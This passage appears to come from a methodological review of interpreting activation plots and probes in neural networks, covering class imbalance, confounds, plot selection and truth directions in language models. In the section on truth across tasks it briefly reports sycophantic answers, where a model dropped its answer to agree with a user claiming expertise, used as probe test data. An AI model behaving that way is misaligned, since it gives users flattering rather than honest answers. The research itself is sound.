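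Large classes have the opposite problem and tend to break up. In a set of 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain, sorted into eight bundles, t-SNE split bundles into several islands at the usual perplexity of 30. The best overall value was about 606, but one large bundle needed 1,331 before all its points were linked. At still higher values, other bundles began to run together. No single perplexity suited every bundle, so a plot of unequal classes can show one class in fragments and another merged with its neighbours.

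Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found a related effect in artificial data with 15 clusters of 100, 1,000 or 2,000 points. At a perplexity of 155, t-SNE drew the five clusters of 100 points together, which was helpful here because they belonged to a common group. In real data from the retina, several rare but very distinct cell types appeared in the middle of the plot instead of at its edge. This fits the finding by Bergam and colleagues that t-SNE hides outliers. A small island near the centre may therefore be the most unusual class in the layer.

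Comparing the density of points between conditions is risky for the same reasons. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* reports that whole populations of cells can seem to exist in only one condition, then disappear when the number of neighbours changes.

### Unequal combinations of two variables

Balancing each variable separately isn't enough. Suppose a researcher has these samples:

| | Large | Small |
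|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90 | 10 |
| Task B | 10 | 90 |

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of samples from tasks A and B, with 90% of task A samples large and 90% of task B samples small. Task and size are each balanced overall, but a probe can score 90% on size from a layer that encodes only the task, by answering "large" in task A and "small" in task B. Its balanced accuracy is also 90%, and its AUC is 0.90. A PCA or t-SNE plot coloured by size would show two clusters, each 90% one colour. To expose the shortcut, the researcher has to compute accuracy separately for each combination of task and size. Accuracy is 100% for "A, large" and "B, small" and 0% for the other two, an average of 50%.

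Unequal class sizes also distort coding directions. In the shared toy code, the arrow from the mean of all small samples to the mean of all large ones should be (2, 0, 0). With these counts it is (2, 4.8, 0), which is 67 degrees off and points mostly along the task coordinate. Calculating the arrow within each task and then averaging across tasks gives (2, 0, 0).

Holding out a whole task removes the shortcut, because all the training samples then come from the same task. Ordinary accuracy can still mislead. If the layer encodes only the task, a probe trained on task A will predict "large" for almost every sample. In task B that is correct for only 10% of the samples, which looks like a reversed code. Balanced accuracy gives 50%, which is chance level.

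### Evening out the sample

The simplest remedy is to use the same number of samples from every condition. In the example, this means keeping 10 from each and discarding 160 of the 200. The loss matters for probes because a linear boundary in a layer of 100 units can split 40 points into any two groups.

Reweighting keeps all the samples but counts each rare one more heavily, here nine times as much as a common one. It works for probes and for PCA, where the weights go into the covariance matrix. The standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 72. That is better than 40 but far below 200, because the result depends heavily on 20 samples. If one of them is mislabelled, that error also counts nine times as much.

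A third option is to draw equal samples many times and average the scores. This uses all the common samples, though each probe still trains on only 40. The same 20 rare samples appear in every draw, so the spread of scores between draws understates the uncertainty. t-SNE plots can't be averaged, but a researcher can check whether a pattern appears in most of them.

For t-SNE, the practical choice is to sample equally from each class. The standard formulas don't include weights, and duplicating rare samples creates artificial clumps because the copies are at zero distance from each other. Duplicates are also dangerous for probes, because copies of one sample can end up in both the training and test sets. Perplexity may need to be lowered after sampling, because a setting that suited 90 points can be too high for 10.

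Class sizes should be equalised after any filtering. In *Decreased Expression of CD69 on T Cells in Tuberculosis Infection Resisters*, the researchers cut each group of subjects to 50,000 recorded events, then kept only one type of immune cell and ran t-SNE on those cells. If this type was more common in one group than in another, the groups were unequal again when t-SNE was run.

A researcher can also plot class means, so that each class counts once. Kobak and Berens did this with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances between points, and the plot clearly showed the three groups in their artificial data. But the mean of 10 samples has three times the random error of the mean of 90, so a rare class may look distinctive by chance.

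None of these methods can make up for a condition that has no examples. If task B never includes a large example, we can't tell from the data whether the layer would encode large examples the same way in both tasks.

### When the training data are unequal

Resampling the activation vectors can't undo the effect of imbalanced training data, because the imbalance has already changed the network's weights. To detect that effect, a researcher has to train networks on data with different class proportions and analyse them all with the same balanced sample.

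Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, did this with photographs of plants, insects and mammals, each divided into two classes. They used supervised contrastive learning, a method that pulls activation vectors from the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The total number of training images stayed the same. They then trained a linear layer on a balanced set and tested it on another:

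| Training mixture | Plants | Insects | Mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 80.8% |
| 95/5 | 56.2% | 62.6% | 54.4% |
| 99/1 | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

Most of the loss came from how the original method used the images, not from having too few images of the rare class. A modified method that used the labels of only the rare class reached 89.8% and 85.4% on plants with the same unequal mixtures, so the images contained enough information.

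Training on unequal classes had moved nearly all the activation vectors, from both classes, towards a single point. A measure of the distances within each class wrongly suggested success because those distances were close to zero. Comparing neighbours revealed the problem, since only about half of a point's near neighbours belonged to its own class. UMAP plots partly hid the collapse because they show relative distances, so tiny differences can fill the plot. t-SNE would have the same weakness, since shrinking all the distances by the same factor doesn't change its plot.

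Resampling during training did not easily solve the problem either. With ordinary training and 1% of images in the rare class, discarding common images gave 58.7% on plants and repeating rare ones gave 50.0%, which is chance. Giving rare images more weight gave 60.1%. The researchers suggest that discarding images left too little variety, with only 188 to 249 in total, and that repetition led the network to memorise the rare images.

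With more than two classes, the rare ones can merge with one another. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, call this minority collapse. They studied a version of the simplified model that theorists use to explain neural collapse. Each class has a vector of output weights, and the network chooses an answer by comparing the activation vector with all of them. When classes are equal in size, the weight vectors spread out evenly. As the common classes grow, the rare classes' vectors move closer together, and in the researchers' calculations they become identical at a finite ratio of class sizes. The researchers proved this only for the limit where the ratio goes to infinity. The vectors merge because common classes make up nearly all of the training error, so a network whose weights can't grow without limit uses its weights to tell the common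 classes apart.

They confirmed the prediction in two types of image network, each trained on two datasets with ten classes. In another test, they kept five or six images of each rare class and added more and more images of the common ones. Performance on the rare classes got worse, although their training data hadn't changed. The experiments measured the output weights, so they don't show whether the rare classes also merge in the hidden layer. A probe trained on equal numbers of new examples from each class could test this.

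The frequency of pretraining data matters in language models too. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as that between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map from the model's activation vector for the subject ("France") to the vector from which it predicts the answer ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's vector and checked how often the edit made the model give a different subject's answer.

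The success rate was strongly correlated with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training text (r = 0.82). On average, it exceeded 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which the researchers had checkpoints, how early in training a relation passed the threshold made little difference. Some relations below the threshold also had a good linear map. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the training text to see whether the maps changed with it, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

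These results complicate any comparison between a common task and a rare one. If a probe for size transfers poorly to task B, the network may have seen too few examples of that task to encode size clearly in it at all. If a balanced probe trained on task B also does poorly, the researcher would need to train another network with more examples of task B.

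## Other causes of visible class separation

Classes of equal size can also separate in a plot for reasons unrelated to the concept that the colours stand for. To get from "the colours separate" to "the layer represents the concept", a researcher has to assume five things:

1. The gap exists in the layer, and the plotting method didn't create it.
2. The network created the gap and didn't just pass it on from the input.
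3. The concept is responsible for the gap, not some other property that varies with it.
4. Classes correspond to clusters, so a class that the layer encodes forms one group in the plot.
5. The plot is typical of those the researcher could have shown.

Any one of these can be false on its own, yet researchers often rely on the argument. In the 71 papers that Cashman and colleagues reviewed, the most common reason for making a plot was to confirm something rather than to look for new ideas. One team tested 41 honey samples with an "electronic tongue" and took the separate groups in a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify the flower each honey came from. But the plot could have looked the same if each flower's honey had come from a different region.

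Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier instead, because it can use all the measurements rather than two summary axes. This avoids distortions from plotting, but a classifier would use a difference between regions just as readily.

### Gaps that the plotting method creates

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. They used UMAP to plot the final layer's activation vectors just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer. The points formed ten groups, one for each digit, with continuous threads between neighbouring groups. Points on the same thread had column sums with the same last digit but differed in the carry from the columns to the right. For example, a column sum of 1 produces the digit 1, 2 or 3 when the carry is 0, 1 or 2.

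In another figure, the threads in the final layer were broken into fragments. This figure followed the points through all the layers with Aligned UMAP, a variant that penalises moving a point far from its place in the previous layer's plot. Wen and colleagues attribute the fragments to this penalty, which kept the points near the tight clusters they had formed in earlier layers. The explanation is plausible, since ordinary UMAP showed the threads intact, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the penalty.

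The unbroken version could also be wrong. t-SNE showed the threads too, but t-SNE and UMAP both work from near neighbours, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. PCA showed only the ten digit groups. Stronger evidence comes from distances the researchers measured in all 2,560 dimensions. Along most threads, the distance from the middle group grew steadily as the amount carried from the right, before rounding down, moved away from that group's value. This supports the order of the points along a thread, but it doesn't rule out small gaps between them.

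### Differences already present in the input

In the same study, some clusters came from the input. The plots for layers 1 to 23 showed ten large clusters, one for each possible value of the digit the model had just written. A language model receives its own last token as its next input, so these clusters required no arithmetic. Probes could barely predict the digit the model was about to write until layer 24, where the clusters suddenly merged into a single oval.

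Anyone who coloured the early plots by the previous digit would see nearly perfect separation and could mistake it for a sign that the model was computing the sum. Similarly, in Kutluozen and colleagues' drawn scenes, a linear probe could read the position coordinates from the pixels.

Activations taken after a model has answered are especially misleading. If the model has just written "large" or "small", the two classes have different input tokens, which is enough to separate them. For this reason, *Excess Separability*, which tests whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions before, uses only activations from before the answer.

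If the raw input already has a gap between the classes, a gap in the layer isn't evidence that the network computed the concept. The layer may still encode the concept, because the input has to contain enough information to determine whether a number is large, and some of that information may be easy to read.

### Labels that vary with something else

Suppose a researcher gives a language model numbers and calls those above 1,000 large. Large numbers have more digits, and usually more tokens, so the last token comes later in the text. The classes could therefore separate in a plot because of length, position or size. Testing a probe on a second task wouldn't show which, because large numbers would be longer there too.

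Token position alone can strongly affect how separate classes look. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector before the first layer. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) shows that these position vectors lie along a helix, so tokens from different parts of a text start out in different places. If one class consisted of single words with no start marker and the other of whole sentences, the massive activations at the first token could also put the two classes far apart.

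Differences in wording can be harder to notice. To study whether language models memorize their training data, researchers often use WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts from before and after the models' training cutoff. The two groups differ in topic and style, and *Excess Separability* cites earlier work in which a classifier told them apart without using the model. A probe on one model's activations scored an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. On other models, where the seen and unseen questions came from the same dataset, the same method scored 0.540 and 0.519, close to chance. Those models had seen the questions only once or twice, so weak memorization may also explain the low scores.

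### Classes that aren't clusters

A class can consist of several clusters. In the digit network, "large" covers 5, 6, 7 and 8, and each digit forms its own cluster. Clusters can also have no matching label. In the addition study, each of the ten large clusters contained ten smaller ones, and the researchers could only guess that these reflected an even earlier digit or the carry.

When an expected cluster is missing or broken, the cause may be the layer, the neighbour setting or the final layout. van der Hoorn and colleagues tell these apart by examining the links between neighbours that t-SNE and UMAP calculate before they place any points. Precision is the measure described earlier, the share of link weight that stays within a class. Recall, which they calculate for each point, is

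s / (s + u),

where s is the number of neighbours with the same label and u is the number of points with that label that it can't reach through any chain of same-label links. (A stricter version requires direct links.) If a point has 15 neighbours of its own class but can't reach 600 other members, its recall is 15/615, or about 2%.

Low precision with a small neighbourhood means the classes are mixed in the full space, at least by the distance measure used. High precision with low recall means the class is split up, either because it has several clusters or because the neighbourhood is too small. In their example with three clusters of 50 points, t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 broke each cluster into many small ones, and precision was perfect but recall was very low. At a perplexity of 5, both were perfect.

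If both numbers are high but the plot still splits a class, the layout caused the split. This happened when the researchers ran UMAP twice on their nerve-fibre data with identical settings. In one plot, another class cut a bundle of fibres in two, while in the other the bundle was whole. The bundle's recall was very high, so its points were connected in the data and the cut was an artifact. The second plot had a better silhouette score, but that score was calculated from the plots and couldn't be used to tell which was closer to the data. The addition threads could be checked the same way. If the points on a thread form one connected group in the final layer's neighbour links, the layout caused the fragments.

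The researchers also use precision and recall to choose the perplexity. This is reasonable when the classes are known to be real and the plot only has to display them clearly. It is a problem when the plot is meant as evidence for the classes, because the perplexity was chosen to fit the labels.

### When different languages mix in a plot

People also infer the reverse, that a layer doesn't encode a concept when the concept's colours mix in a plot of the layer's activations. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, gave two language models the same reasoning questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. In PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots, the points grouped by language in the layers near the input and output but mixed in the middle layers. They concluded that the middle layers move away from the surface form of a language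 and encode "more universal semantic representations".

They also measured similarity in the full activation space. For English and Chinese versions of the same logic questions in Llama-3-8B, the average cosine similarity between activation vectors rose from 0.58 in the first layer to 0.85 in the thirteenth, then fell to 0.36 in the last. Different questions in the same language became less similar in the middle layers, so the rise wasn't just due to all the vectors becoming more alike. This is good evidence that content matters more than language in those layers. The exact values depend on the prompt format, though, and the researchers put the answer options before the question to make the pattern more pronounced.

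The middle layers could still encode the language despite this evidence. If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.85, the difference between them has length √(2 − 2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.55. Suppose that a tenth of this, 0.055, points in the same direction for every question, and that the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.01. The two languages are then 5.5 standard deviations apart, so a linear probe would identify the language correctly more than 99% of the time. A gap of 0.055 would nevertheless be invisible in a plot dominated by differences between questions.

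The model also has to answer in the right language, so it must keep that information somewhere, although later layers could retrieve it from other token positions. A researcher could check whether these vectors contain the information by training a language probe on some questions and testing it on others. Training a second probe on the content of English questions and testing it on Chinese ones would show whether the vectors represent content the same way in both languages, and both probes could succeed in the same layer.

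### Choosing one plot from many

A researcher who tries PCA, t-SNE and UMAP on each layer of a 20-layer model gets 60 plots. Suppose two meaningless groups have a 5% chance of looking separate in any one plot. If the plots were independent, the chance that the groups would look separate in at least one of the 60 would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Plots of neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real figure is lower, but trying different seeds and perplexities gives many more chances of a misleading plot.

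Readers usually can't tell how much selection went into a published plot. Cashman and colleagues found that most papers named their software but didn't mention optional settings such as perplexity. Many researchers had probably used the defaults, which at least aren't chosen to suit the result. Plots that fail to show separation can also go unpublished. The chemists who couldn't separate their turmeric species with PCA described that result in words and marked it "data not shown".

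Researchers can avoid the problem by showing all the plots. Shao and colleagues print one for every layer, method and dataset, 720 in all. In one figure, Ning and colleagues keep six dimensions instead of two and show all 15 pairs of axes.

A researcher who wants to highlight the best plot can correct for the choice by repeating it with shuffled labels:

1. Score every plot by how often a point's nearest neighbour has the same colour, and record the best score.
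2. Shuffle the labels, score every plot again and record the new best.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times. If k of the shuffled bests match or beat the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.

Shuffling the labels is quick because the points stay where they are and only the colours change. Points from the same text should keep a common label in the shuffle, since they tend to be neighbours anyway.

Choosing the groups by looking at the plot and then testing whether they differ is a worse form of selection. If a researcher splits 100 points from a single bell-shaped cloud at the middle of the first principal component, the averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and a t-test gives a highly significant t of about 13. Cashman and colleagues object to t-tests on PCA results in general, but the objection is much weaker if the researcher fixed the groups and the component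 in advance.

### Checking the input, the full space and the confounds

If a plot of some layer separates large from small, the researcher can first plot the raw inputs using the same procedure, samples and settings. For images these are the pixels, and for text they can be the average of the token vectors before the first layer. The researcher can also plot the same layer's activations in an untrained copy of the network, like the random-initialization baseline for probes. If either plot shows the same gap, training isn't needed to explain it.

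The next step is to measure the separation in the full space, since the three plots can differ because of their layout. A linear probe tested on held-out samples gives a score for the inputs, the untrained network and the trained network. The researcher should tune the probe's penalty separately for each.

Shuffling labels can then test for a known confound, but only if the shuffle preserves the confound. Imagine 100 long prompts, 80 of them "large", and 100 short prompts, 20 of them "large". A probe that detects only length scores 80%:

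| Labels | Probe that reads only length | Probe that reads size |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 100% |
| Shuffled across all prompts | about 50% | about 50% |
| Shuffled among prompts of the same length | about 80% | at most about 80% |

The length probe scores higher on the real labels than on labels shuffled across all prompts, so it seems to detect size. Shuffling labels only among prompts of the same length keeps 80 "large" labels among the long prompts and 20 among the short ones, so a probe retrained on these labels can still score 80% from length alone. With this shuffle, only the probe that reads size scores higher on the real labels. If every long prompt were "large" and every short one "small", shuffling within each length would change nothing, and the researcher would need new prompts.

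*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses this control. The experimenters copied activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict which vectors would lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning had worked more often in previous research, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the experimenters shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.84 with the real labels and 0.55 with the shuffled ones.

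Position didn't explain transfer between tasks either, as the control probes scored only 0.52 on tasks they weren't trained on. The three arithmetic tasks transferred better to one another than to or from other types of task, but they were also the only ones with numerical answers, so this transfer could reflect the answer format as well as arithmetic.

A researcher can cover confounds that are hard to list individually by training the best possible classifier on surface features alone. *Excess Separability* combines average token vectors, counts of short character sequences, simple measures such as length and the share of digits, and how predictable the text is to a different language model not trained on the data. It trains the same kind of probe on these features as on the activations.

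Subtracting the surface score from the activation score seems like the natural next step, but it can create an effect from nothing. With limited data, adding uninformative features makes a probe less accurate, so a bigger set of surface features can give a lower baseline. The paper demonstrates this with simulated models that have no memory of the questions, using a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time:

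| Number of surface features | Surface accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

The paper's alternative is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If Aₗ is the accuracy in layer l, B is the surface accuracy and the weights wₗ add up to zero, then

Σ wₗ(Aₗ − B) = Σ wₗAₗ,

so the baseline cancels. But surface differences can themselves become easier or harder to read in deeper layers. To correct for this, the method subtracts the same sum for two groups of unseen questions that differ on the surface. In real models, the correction varied more from one random split to another than the test statistic did under shuffled labels. Allowing for this changed the paper's only significant result from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745.

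Removing the surface differences before collecting any activations is safer. *Excess Separability* sets the standard that someone who sees only the text shouldn't be able to guess the group better than chance. In the number example, a researcher could use only three-digit numbers and put the boundary at 550, so that large and small numbers are equally long. Some surface cues, such as the first digit, would remain, so the researcher can also train the surface classifier on task A and test it on task B. If it transfers as well as a probe on the layer, the probe's transfer isn't evidence that the network has formed a shared code of its own.

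## Truth, hidden rules and task identity in language models

Surface cues are an even bigger problem for abstract variables such as truth, because making a true statement false requires changing its words. Researchers have still looked for such variables in language models, often after a plot showed separate clusters.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The true and false statements formed separate groups in a plot of the first two principal components of the models' hidden activations. Truth, or something that varied with it, therefore accounted for much of the variance. Marks and Tegmark then trained linear probes on some kinds of statement and tested them on others.

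*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a classifier given only the words. After training on comparisons between numbers, probes on a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model both classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. The word classifier scored 49%, so shared wording doesn't explain the transfer.

Probes trained only on "larger than" statements did much worse on "smaller than" statements. The 70B probe scored 55%, the 13B probe 7% and the word classifier 0%. This is probably because a "larger than" statement that starts with a high number is usually true, while a "smaller than" statement that starts with one is usually false. The 13B probe seems to have relied on a similar cue.

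Negation can reverse the direction too. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) explains this with two directions, one that separates true from false in every statement and one that flips when the statement contains "not". These correspond to the constant part s and the flipping part i of the toy codes.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two depends on the layer. They trained probes on plain statements about cities in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked the negated statements correctly.

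At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the constant one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. If we treat these shares as the squared lengths of i and s, the earlier formula gives an alignment of roughly −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The equality of the two directions therefore seems to be a temporary stage in the model's processing.

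Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes on early layers mainly capture whether a statement is negated. But every statement in the negated test set contains "not", so a probe that detected only negation couldn't rank them in the wrong order. The early layers more likely encode whether the city and the country belong together. When they do, a plain statement is true and a negated one is false.

### Truth across different tasks

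Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, turned to a harder variable, whether a model's own answer is correct. They used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and seven sets of questions:

- general knowledge: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA
- questions about a given passage: SQuAD
- biology: BioASQ
- arithmetic word problems: SVAMP and GSM8K

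Another language model marked the answers. The main results come from the last layer of the Qwen model, at the token that ends the answer.

Probes transferred well between the general-knowledge sets but poorly between most others. The cosine between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5, though it exceeded 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Pairs with higher cosines transferred better (r = 0.59). When the researchers trained a probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh, it classified 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones as correct on average. That is a balanced accuracy of 59%, although part of the drop in accuracy may come from a badly placed threshold.

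A further test supports their conclusion that the codes differ. They combined the other six probes' directions in a weighted sum, using labelled answers from the seventh set to choose the best weights. This still did worse than a probe trained freely on the seventh set, so the trained probe's direction lay partly outside the space spanned by the other six.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. "Orthogonal" overstates the result, because two random directions in a layer of 3,584 units typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. As the toy example showed, a perfectly shared code could produce the t-SNE plot that Azizian and colleagues cite, in which answers cluster by task and correctness makes only a minor difference within clusters. They also found that the sum of the separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all the tasks, and took this as a sign that the directions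 don't overlap, but the sum would work just as well if the directions were parallel.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that some truth directions are general and others are specific to one kind of truth. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on a set with inverted expectations and on sycophantic answers, where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

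The inverted set began with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on those labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. With the labels swapped, the score would be 0.72, so the probe partly tracked literal truth.

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on every kind of data, and it worked on all of them. This doesn't prove that a general direction exists, as they claim it does, because a single probe can read even the separate toy code in both tasks. The transfer between the five kinds of truth is much better evidence. The researchers also suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones. When they added directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model, most of the specific ones slightly increased its preference for correct answers, but the general one reduced it.

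They also argue that ordinary cosines understate how similar two probes are. Their alternative weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose a layer has two independent units with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is −0.8, but the weighted one is 0.83, because the second unit barely varies and hardly affects either probe.

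This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). Much of that success follows from the formula, which gives the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If probe B identifies truth correctly on that data and probe A's output rises and falls with B's, A must succeed as well. Still, the example shows that the low cosines in Azizian and colleagues' study don't establish separate codes, and that study's failed transfers remain the stronger evidence for them.

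Chat training seems to weaken the link between truth and sycophancy. Probes trained on ordinary truths (excluding ethics) detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Difficulty matters too. In layer 25 of the model that Poulis and colleagues studied, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" judged statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. These statements have very little wording in common with sums, so the result is strong evidence for a shared code. But a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when there were five cities. A probe trained on five cities scored 0.82, so the information was there in a different format. (The harder statements were also longer.)

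A probe can fail to transfer because its training labels correlate with superficial features of the answers. Correct answers may tend to be shorter in one set of questions but not in another, so a probe that relies on length will fail on the second set. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and having the probe predict whether the added word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with each word, so its length and style could not help the probe.

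They trained nonlinear probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA. In Gemma-2-2b, the probes' AUROC was 0.745 on HaluEval and 0.653 on PopQA, compared with 0.654 and 0.541 for probes that predicted correctness directly. Probes trained on the new labels scored higher in five of six comparisons across three models. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

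Bhandari and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes usually beat linear ones, and concluded that a single direction misses some of the information about correctness. Their labels are another possible explanation. "True" is right after a correct answer and wrong after an incorrect one, and "False" is the reverse, so the four combinations alternate like the labels in the reversed toy code. Even if the layer encodes the answer's correctness along a single direction, a linear probe can't separate that pattern unless the model has already compared the word with the answer.

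A probe's successful transfer doesn't show what it detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites research that used cases where objective correctness and the model's judgement of itself conflict to separate the two, and found that transfer alone can't distinguish them.

### A hidden rule

A model can also encode a rule that its input never states. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* adapts a task much like the one Bernardi and colleagues gave their monkeys. Each session has four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq". Each word has one correct answer, "left" or "right", which earns $25 or $5. After 15 to 32 trials, the hidden context changes without warning, and every correct answer switches to the other side.

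After a switch, the new answer for one word is enough to work out the other three, but someone who learns each word separately will get them wrong at first. The researchers therefore classified a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the next new word after the first evidence of a switch. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt listed every earlier trial with its word, correct answer and reward. Inference appeared in 16.2% of sessions, and more often in larger models.

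The researchers took activation vectors from just before the model answered, joined those from all the intermediate layers and kept only correct trials. Two contexts, two answers and two rewards make eight conditions, each of which is one word in one context. They scored all 35 balanced dichotomies, then ran a second analysis that trained a context probe on two words and tested it on the other two:

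| Analysis | Measure for context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 dichotomies | Decoding | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| 35 dichotomies | CCGP | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| 35 dichotomies | Parallelism score | 0.468 | 0.549 |
| Pairs of words | Decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Pairs of words | CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Pairs of words | Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

Context scored higher on all three measures in sessions with inference than in sessions without it, but answer, reward and word pair did not. Word identity was almost perfectly decodable in both kinds of session, with a CCGP of about 0.99.

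The two analyses probably give such different CCGP values because they hold out conditions differently. The first holds out one word from each context, and in 12 of its 16 splits these are different words. If it holds out "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2, then "baf" appears only in context 2 during training and "teq" only in context 1, so a probe that partly relies on the words will get both test conditions wrong. The second analysis avoids this problem because each word appears equally in both contexts.

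In this fairer analysis, CCGP is nearly as high as ordinary decoding in both kinds of session. So even in sessions without inference, the context code generalized across conditions about as well as it could be decoded. Sessions with inference seem to differ mainly in how strongly the layer encodes context, and much less in whether the code is abstract.

Model size may also be a confound. Larger models showed inference more often, and context was easier to decode in them. The significance test shuffled the labels "with inference" and "without inference" across all sessions rather than within each model, so the two groups could differ because they contain different models. But model size can't explain why the context code was less abstract on error trials within sessions that showed inference.

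The scores before each new word appeared were even higher, with a context CCGP of 0.911 in sessions with inference, but this doesn't show that the code was abstract. The researchers sorted these activations by the upcoming trial's answer and reward, which depend on a word the model hasn't seen yet. All the conditions within a context are therefore random samples of the same activity, so generalizing to a held-out condition is no harder than generalizing to held-out random trials. As expected, decoding was almost identical at 0.921.

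The difference between sessions was largest in the upper third of the layers, where CCGP rose from 0.814 to 0.916 in the analysis by pairs of words. In the analysis of 35 dichotomies, decoding rose from 0.701 to 0.881 in the upper layers and stayed at about 0.71 in the middle layers. It also rose in the lower layers, from 0.346 to 0.449, but both scores are below chance, so the rise isn't evidence that context became readable there.

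The study's plots show tidy parallel planes for the two contexts. Some of the plots use axes chosen with the labels, including the directions that decode context, answer and reward, and choosing axes this way makes a tidy picture more likely. The researchers use the plots only as illustrations and base their conclusions on the scores.

They then ran two training experiments. In the first, they trained the models to predict the answers and rewards in new sessions with different invented words. In the second, they rewarded the models only for parallel coding directions, without training them to predict any text. For example, the aim was for the arrow from one context to the other to be the same for every combination of answer and reward.

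| | Original models | Trained on the task | Trained on the geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the next new word after a switch | 45% | 77% | 63% |

Training on the task also raised the parallelism score for context from 0.481 to 0.638. The geometry and the behaviour therefore improved together, but the geometry could be a by-product of learning to answer.

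The second experiment comes closer to testing whether the geometry helps. When the researchers applied the training only to the lower layers, accuracy rose by a non-significant 5 percentage points, compared with 17 in the middle layers and 21 in the upper ones. However, the training also gave the models information about the task, because it used the true context and correct answer for every trial to decide which directions should be parallel. A useful control would be to make arbitrary groups of conditions parallel. If inference improved just as much, the correct labels would not explain the improvement.

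### Task vectors

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it will probably continue with "dirty". Hendel and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the activation vector at the last arrow and called it the task vector. They collected 50 for each task from LLaMA 7B, using different examples and queries, and plotted them with t-SNE. Each task formed its own cluster. In the full space, vectors from the same task were also closer to each other than to vectors from other tasks, so the clusters weren't an artifact of t-SNE.

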